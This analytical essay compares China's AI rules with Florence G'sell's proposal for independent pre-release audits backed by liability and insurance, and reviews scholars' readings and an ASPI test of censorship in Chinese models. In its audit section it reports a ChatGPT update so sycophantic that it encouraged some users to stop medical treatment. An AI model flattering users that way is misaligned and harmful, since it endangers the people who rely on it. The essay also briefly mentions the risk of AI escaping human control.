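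The companion rules also qualify her description of China's AI law as centred on information control. IAPP's *China's new AI rules* argues that the earlier regulations dealt mainly with content, algorithms and data, and that the 2026 rules go well beyond them. But the list of prohibited content in Article 8 still begins with threats to national security and the socialist system, and suicide and dependence come later. The government has added a concern for users' wellbeing without relaxing its political controls.

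### Audits backed by liability and insurance

G'sell doesn't want Europe or America to copy the Chinese system. She wants independent auditors to examine AI models before release, because testing "cannot be left to the people who develop these systems". The 2024 summary already called for developers and outside parties to test models rigorously before deployment. According to the report, as quoted in Down To Earth's *Governments must act on AI risks despite uncertainty, warns report*, watchdogs and NGOs may not be enough to hold companies to their promises.

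In the interview, G'sell gives the example of a ChatGPT update that made the chatbot "sycophantic": it agreed with users so readily that it encouraged some to stop medical treatment. She also mentions seven lawsuits against OpenAI in California over young people who took their own lives after using ChatGPT. In such cases, a court may struggle to decide whether the product was legally defective, since each answer depends partly on what the user typed. G'sell would have the court look at how the company developed, tested and released the model. An audit might catch the fault before release, and it would also leave a record of whether the company had been careful.

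G'sell expects insurers to impose much of the oversight that legislators won't. If an insurer refuses to cover a model without an independent audit, the developer has to get one even if the law doesn't require it. But she concedes that the largest developers are rich enough to do without conventional insurance. This is a serious gap because everyone else's products depend on their models. Insurance would put much more pressure on a small company selling a medical chatbot than on the developer of the chatbot's underlying model.

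Insurers may also be unwilling to take on this role. G'sell notes that some consider hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) uninsurable because past data don't predict a model's behaviour. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 types of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They found that insurers explicitly cover some losses and exclude others, while older policies leave a third group unclear. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers will set prices in ways that make AI companies safer. The Institute for Law & AI quotes them but disagrees, arguing that insurers could reduce harm if policymakers step in to shape the market, which is a more modest hope than G'sell's.

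Another open question is who would choose the auditor. Weil (2026), in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, points out that letting a developer pick and pay its own auditor creates a conflict of interest. Weil would require liability insurance, so that the insurer loses money if it misjudges the risk. G'sell's proposal could meet this objection if the insurer chose the auditor. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* suggests that governments license the verifiers, which would give the state a role again, but only in deciding who is qualified to test.

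China's security assessment, like the audit G'sell proposes, takes place before release. But the company writes the assessment itself, and testers who work for the state then check the chatbot, mainly for banned content. G'sell's auditor would be independent of the developer and would check whether the product is safe for its users. A Chinese company that fails the assessment can't launch, while under G'sell's proposal a company that skips the audit could lose its insurance cover and have a weaker position in court.

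The assessment for AI companions comes closer to what G'sell wants. It covers how a company handles complaints and users in crisis, how long people use the service and how old they are. The company must repeat the assessment after a major technical change. The ban on excessive flattery covers almost exactly the fault in her ChatGPT example. Chinese regulators now ask some of G'sell's questions, but they still rely on the company to answer them, and an official rather than an independent auditor checks the report.

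## Where other scholars read the Chinese rules differently

G'sell's "command-and-control" label for China is close to the usual view. Cheng and Lim (2025), in *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China’s AI Development Path*, summarise that view as a top-down system in which the state pursues technological supremacy and leaves others little room to act. Several scholars think this view leaves things out. Two of their accounts, by Angela Huyue Zhang and Matt Sheehan, are older than G'sell's report, so they are not replies to her.

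### Do the rules restrain the industry or help it?

In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, then a law professor at the University of Hong Kong, argues that the rules mainly encourage AI companies and give the public little protection. She starts from a theory by the legal scholar Richard McAdams, who argues that people obey laws partly because they fear punishment, but that they also learn from a law what others expect and use it to coordinate. McAdams calls these last two effects the "expressive powers" of law.

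Zhang thinks these powers matter especially in China, where judges and officials answer to their superiors and follow government policy when a law is vague. Ministries also send conflicting messages, so a text that several of them have signed is better evidence of what the leadership wants than one ministry's announcement. One of her examples is the E-Commerce Law, whose first draft, in 2017, had eight detailed provisions on data protection. Most of them were dropped after technology companies lobbied against them. Zhang says the lenient final law signalled to investors that the government wanted the industry to grow.

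Investors needed reassurance in 2023 because a crackdown between 2020 and 2022 had cut the value of China's large technology companies by more than $1 trillion. In Zhang's account, the softer final text of the Interim Measures reassured them and also signaled to courts and regulators that they should treat AI companies leniently. She finds little in it that protects the public, since most of it repeats existing law. For example, it forbids providers to infringe intellectual property but doesn't specify whether training a model on copyrighted work counts as infringement.

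G'sell's evidence on enforcement runs to early 2024. She found that nobody had yet used the AI rules to hold a Chinese company accountable for AI-related infringements. On 31 August 2023, about two weeks after the Interim Measures took effect, eleven companies, including Baidu and SenseTime, got permission to launch their services. More than 40 models and applications had permission by January 2024. Lawyers she interviewed in December 2023 said that many companies now only had to register with a local office. The courts were accommodating too. In November 2023 the Beijing Internet Court held that an image made with the generator Stable Diffusion could be protected by copyright, and the presiding judge later said that such protection would encourage people to create with AI.

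This is good evidence that the rules didn't stop large companies from launching products, but weaker evidence of general leniency. A lack of penalties in the first few months could also mean that companies obeyed, or that officials acted without publishing a decision. Zhang also cites Baidu's founder, Robin Li, who said in January 2024 that China had 238 large language models, of which only about 40 had approval. She takes the gap as a sign of how much AI escapes regulation, but a slow or strict approval process would also produce this gap.

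Later figures are just as ambiguous. In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (2025), Singer and Sheehan report that generative AI filings rose from 64 in 2023 to 238 in 2024. On Zhang's argument, the rise would be a sign that approval had become easier, whereas Singer and Sheehan think officials had become more confident that they could control what the models produce. If the Interim Measures did reassure investors, the effect didn't last. They also report that venture capital funding for Chinese AI start-ups was almost 50 percent lower in the first quarter of 2025 than a year earlier, though a weak economy and American limits on investment in China probably explain much of that.

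G'sell's label still describes what happens to a company that wants to launch a chatbot. Zhang herself calls the security assessment a licensing requirement and says no other country had one. The New York Times' *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules* describes the rules as an extra constraint on companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, which already struggle to get advanced chips. The state had also given more direct orders before the Interim Measures took effect. By February 2023 it had told Tencent and Ant Group not to offer ChatGPT on their platforms, and Apple later had to remove about a hundred chatbot apps from its Chinese store. Those orders fit both accounts, because they restrained app developers and users but also protected Baidu and its domestic rivals from OpenAI.

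Zhang's claim that the public gets little protection is less convincing now that ByteDance and Alibaba have withdrawn AI companions ahead of the 2026 rules.

The CAC could resolve much of this disagreement by publishing refused and abandoned filings, the number of test rounds each one took, and penalties broken down by reason. Many refusals over copyright, privacy or discrimination would be evidence against Zhang's view that the state is lenient except on political content. If nearly all refusals concerned political content, that would support her view, as well as G'sell's remark to Renaissance Numérique that the model is flexible outside its surveillance provisions.

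### Is China the opposite of the US, or a mixture?

On G'sell's spectrum, the EU sits between the United States and China. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024) instead puts China between the US and the EU, which it treats as the centralised system. It describes China as a hybrid that sets rules and social goals nationally, as the EU does, but also writes separate rules for particular uses and lets provinces and companies compete, as the US does. It adds that mid-level officials, academics, companies and think tanks all help to shape China's rules, despite the appearance of central control.

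Chinese local governments are competing to support AI companies. Shenzhen and Shanghai adopted their own AI regulations in 2022, before the Interim Measures, according to Zhang. Both texts call for stricter checks on high-risk AI, but neither explains how to decide what is high-risk, apparently because the cities didn't want to hold the industry back. By March 2024, at least 17 city governments had reportedly promised vouchers to help start-ups pay for computing power. Singer and Sheehan report that Liaoning, a north-eastern province, wants an AI industry worth 100 billion yuan by 2027.

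Most of this concerns subsidies and promotion, while G'sell's distinction is about who sets and enforces the rules. A city that pays for start-ups' computing power still can't let their chatbots discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, which supports G'sell's classification of China. Chun and colleagues describe how China develops AI as much as how it regulates it. Their account would be stronger if provincial offices differed in how they applied the national rules. Approval rates and waiting times for each province would help to show whether they do, as would a model that failed in one province and passed unchanged in another.

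A fixed point on a line also misses change over time. Singer and Sheehan, who work at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, divide Chinese AI policy since 2017 into four periods:

| Period | Technology and economy | Regulation |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | China still catching up; growth of around 6.5% a year | Heavy investment, few rules |
| 2020 to late 2022 | Confidence in facial recognition and similar technology; growth of 8.4% in 2021 | Crackdown on technology companies, first rules on algorithms |
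| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Shock of ChatGPT and US chip controls; growth of 3.1% in 2022 | Softer rules on generative AI, more influence for the state planning commission |
| Since early 2025 | Success of DeepSeek, but a weak economy | Unsettled, with early signs of tightening |

Singer and Sheehan argue that China's leaders tighten control when they feel confident about the country's technology and the economy is doing well, and loosen it when both are in trouble. In early 2025, the start-up DeepSeek released a model that rivalled the best American ones, but the economy stayed weak, so Singer and Sheehan make no firm forecast. Some early signs pointed towards tighter control. Officials in Zhejiang province reportedly screened DeepSeek's potential investors, and some of its staff reportedly had to surrender their passports.

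The pattern is plausible, but it rests on only three completed periods and fits some better than others. The economy grew steadily between 2017 and 2020, yet regulation stayed light. The crackdown began in 2020, when growth fell to 2.3 percent. Confidence in the technology seems to explain more than growth does. The evidence from 2026 is also mixed. The CAC introduced strict rules on AI companions, but its legal bureau defended them as part of a light-footed style of regulation, according to Trivium China's *CAC pursues “small, fast, flexible” approach to AI regulation* (2026).

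The cycle can be reconciled with G'sell's view. In a loose period the state has chosen to be lenient, and companies can do little to hold it to that choice because the courts also follow government policy. G'sell still put China at the far end in September 2024, well into a period that Singer and Sheehan consider relatively relaxed. If they are right, though, her description may soon be out of date. A fair test of their theory would be to predict, from economic and technological data alone, whether the next set of rules will become stricter or softer between draft and final text.

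### Are the rules only about information control?

Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, agrees with G'sell that information control is a central goal of all three sets of rules. He traces the first of them to 2017, when the Communist Party turned against ByteDance's news apps because their algorithms were weakening its hold on public debate. Other aims came later. Journalists and academics had documented how algorithms pushed food delivery workers into dangerous conditions, and the public outcry led officials to add protections for workers. A campaign against large platforms led to the limits on price discrimination. Users also gained the right to an explanation when an algorithm significantly affects their interests.

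Singer and Sheehan say that some of these protections have had practical effects, such as pushing platforms to let users switch recommendations off. But they consider one content rule, the duty to "actively transmit positive energy", too vague to enforce.

Sheehan also thinks that regulators learn from making targeted rules. The CAC reused the algorithm registry for each new set of rules, and so learned which information was useful and which demands companies could meet. He argues that other countries can learn from this method even if they reject the content of the rules. In China, though, experience in questioning AI companies also makes officials better at controlling what the companies' products generate.

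The way officials test models supports G'sell's emphasis. In *The party's AI*, Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) describe a new national standard that requires providers to test a model with at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks. These include discrimination, privacy violations and false information, but the largest group concerns violations of socialist values. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse, and fewer than 5 percent of harmless ones on subjects such as culture and history. According to Singer and Sheehan, CAC teams concentrated on politically sensitive questions when they audited models. The Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* also treats information control as a core requirement of China's approach.

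Ryan and colleagues at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) also tested how Chinese models respond to sensitive images. They collected 160 images on twelve topics, including Tiananmen, Tibet and the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong, and 40 for comparison, such as photos of Black Lives Matter protests. They asked four Chinese models (Alibaba's Qwen, Baidu's ERNIE, Zhipu's GLM and DeepSeek) and two American ones (GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) to describe each image and explain its significance. They ran Qwen and GLM through two hosting companies each, for eight set-ups in total. They ran every test three times with prompts in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, and gathered 14,400 responses.

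Through Alibaba's cloud service, Qwen answered fewer than 30 percent of the prompts with sensitive images. Through an American host, it answered 98 percent in English, 80 percent in simplified Chinese (the script of mainland China) and 65 percent in traditional Chinese (the script of Taiwan and Hong Kong). On its developer's service, GLM answered nothing about party leaders or Uyghur protests, but it answered almost everything through an American host. Much of the censorship therefore came from filters around the models, although Qwen's remaining refusals probably came from the model itself.

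ERNIE and DeepSeek answered nearly every prompt, so counting only refusals understates the censorship. When the researchers showed ERNIE a photo of a Falun Gong protest in London and asked about it in English, it mentioned the Chinese government's persecution of the group. When they asked in simplified Chinese, it called the group a danger to public safety and told the user to resist cults. With images of Tiananmen, the Chinese models tended to leave out words such as "crackdown".

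These results count against Zhang's claim that Chinese regulators have in practice put development ahead of strict information control. But the researchers couldn't test the services used in China, which are the ones the Interim Measures govern, because access required a Chinese phone number or a business account. They chose images likely to trigger censorship, so the refusal rates don't describe everyday use. The DeepSeek model was much smaller than the others and may simply not have recognised some scenes. American models sometimes left out information too. For example, GPT-5 described Hu Jintao, China's former president, only as a man in formal clothes, which the researchers attributed to OpenAI's privacy rules. The Human Rights Foundation, an advocacy group, funded the study, but ASPI has published the models' responses for others to check.

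The tests covered only information control, so they also can't show that it is the only purpose of the rules. A similar experiment on discrimination or privacy would show whether companies take those duties as seriously, and comparing penalties and failed filings for each kind of violation would show whether officials take them as seriously too.

The view that the rules go well beyond information control is harder to defend for severe risks, such as people losing control of an advanced AI system. But Chinese leaders have begun to discuss these risks. In July 2024 a meeting of senior party officials called for a system to supervise AI safety, and Xi Jinping has since warned the Politburo that AI could bring unprecedented risks. Around the time of DeepSeek's breakthrough, sixteen Chinese companies made safety commitments much like those that companies from around the world had made at a summit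 in Seoul. The China AI Safety and Development Association launched a few weeks later and presents itself as the counterpart of other countries' AI safety institutes. Singer and Sheehan find its claim to strong government support credible.

It is often unclear which risks Chinese officials mean by *anquan*, which Sheehan notes can be translated as either "safety" or "security". Singer and Sheehan say that "AI safety" in China used to mean mostly content control. Terzer (2026), in *Shengyi Zhang on AI safety, geopolitical competition*, interviews a consultant who sees a growing focus on AI safety in China, a term that could cover anything from runaway AI to banned content. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* finds that Chinese authorities still focus mainly on information security and content, and are less concerned about catastrophic misuse or loss of control. It also finds that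 leading Chinese labs generally treat safety as a matter of compliance rather than a research priority. Such labs are unlikely to do much about risks that the binding rules leave out.

Most evidence of official concern consists of speeches, voluntary commitments and new institutions. A binding duty to test whether models could help with biological weapons or escape human control would be a much clearer change. If officials then held back a politically compliant model for failing such a test, it would be hard to argue that Chinese AI regulation is mainly about information control.
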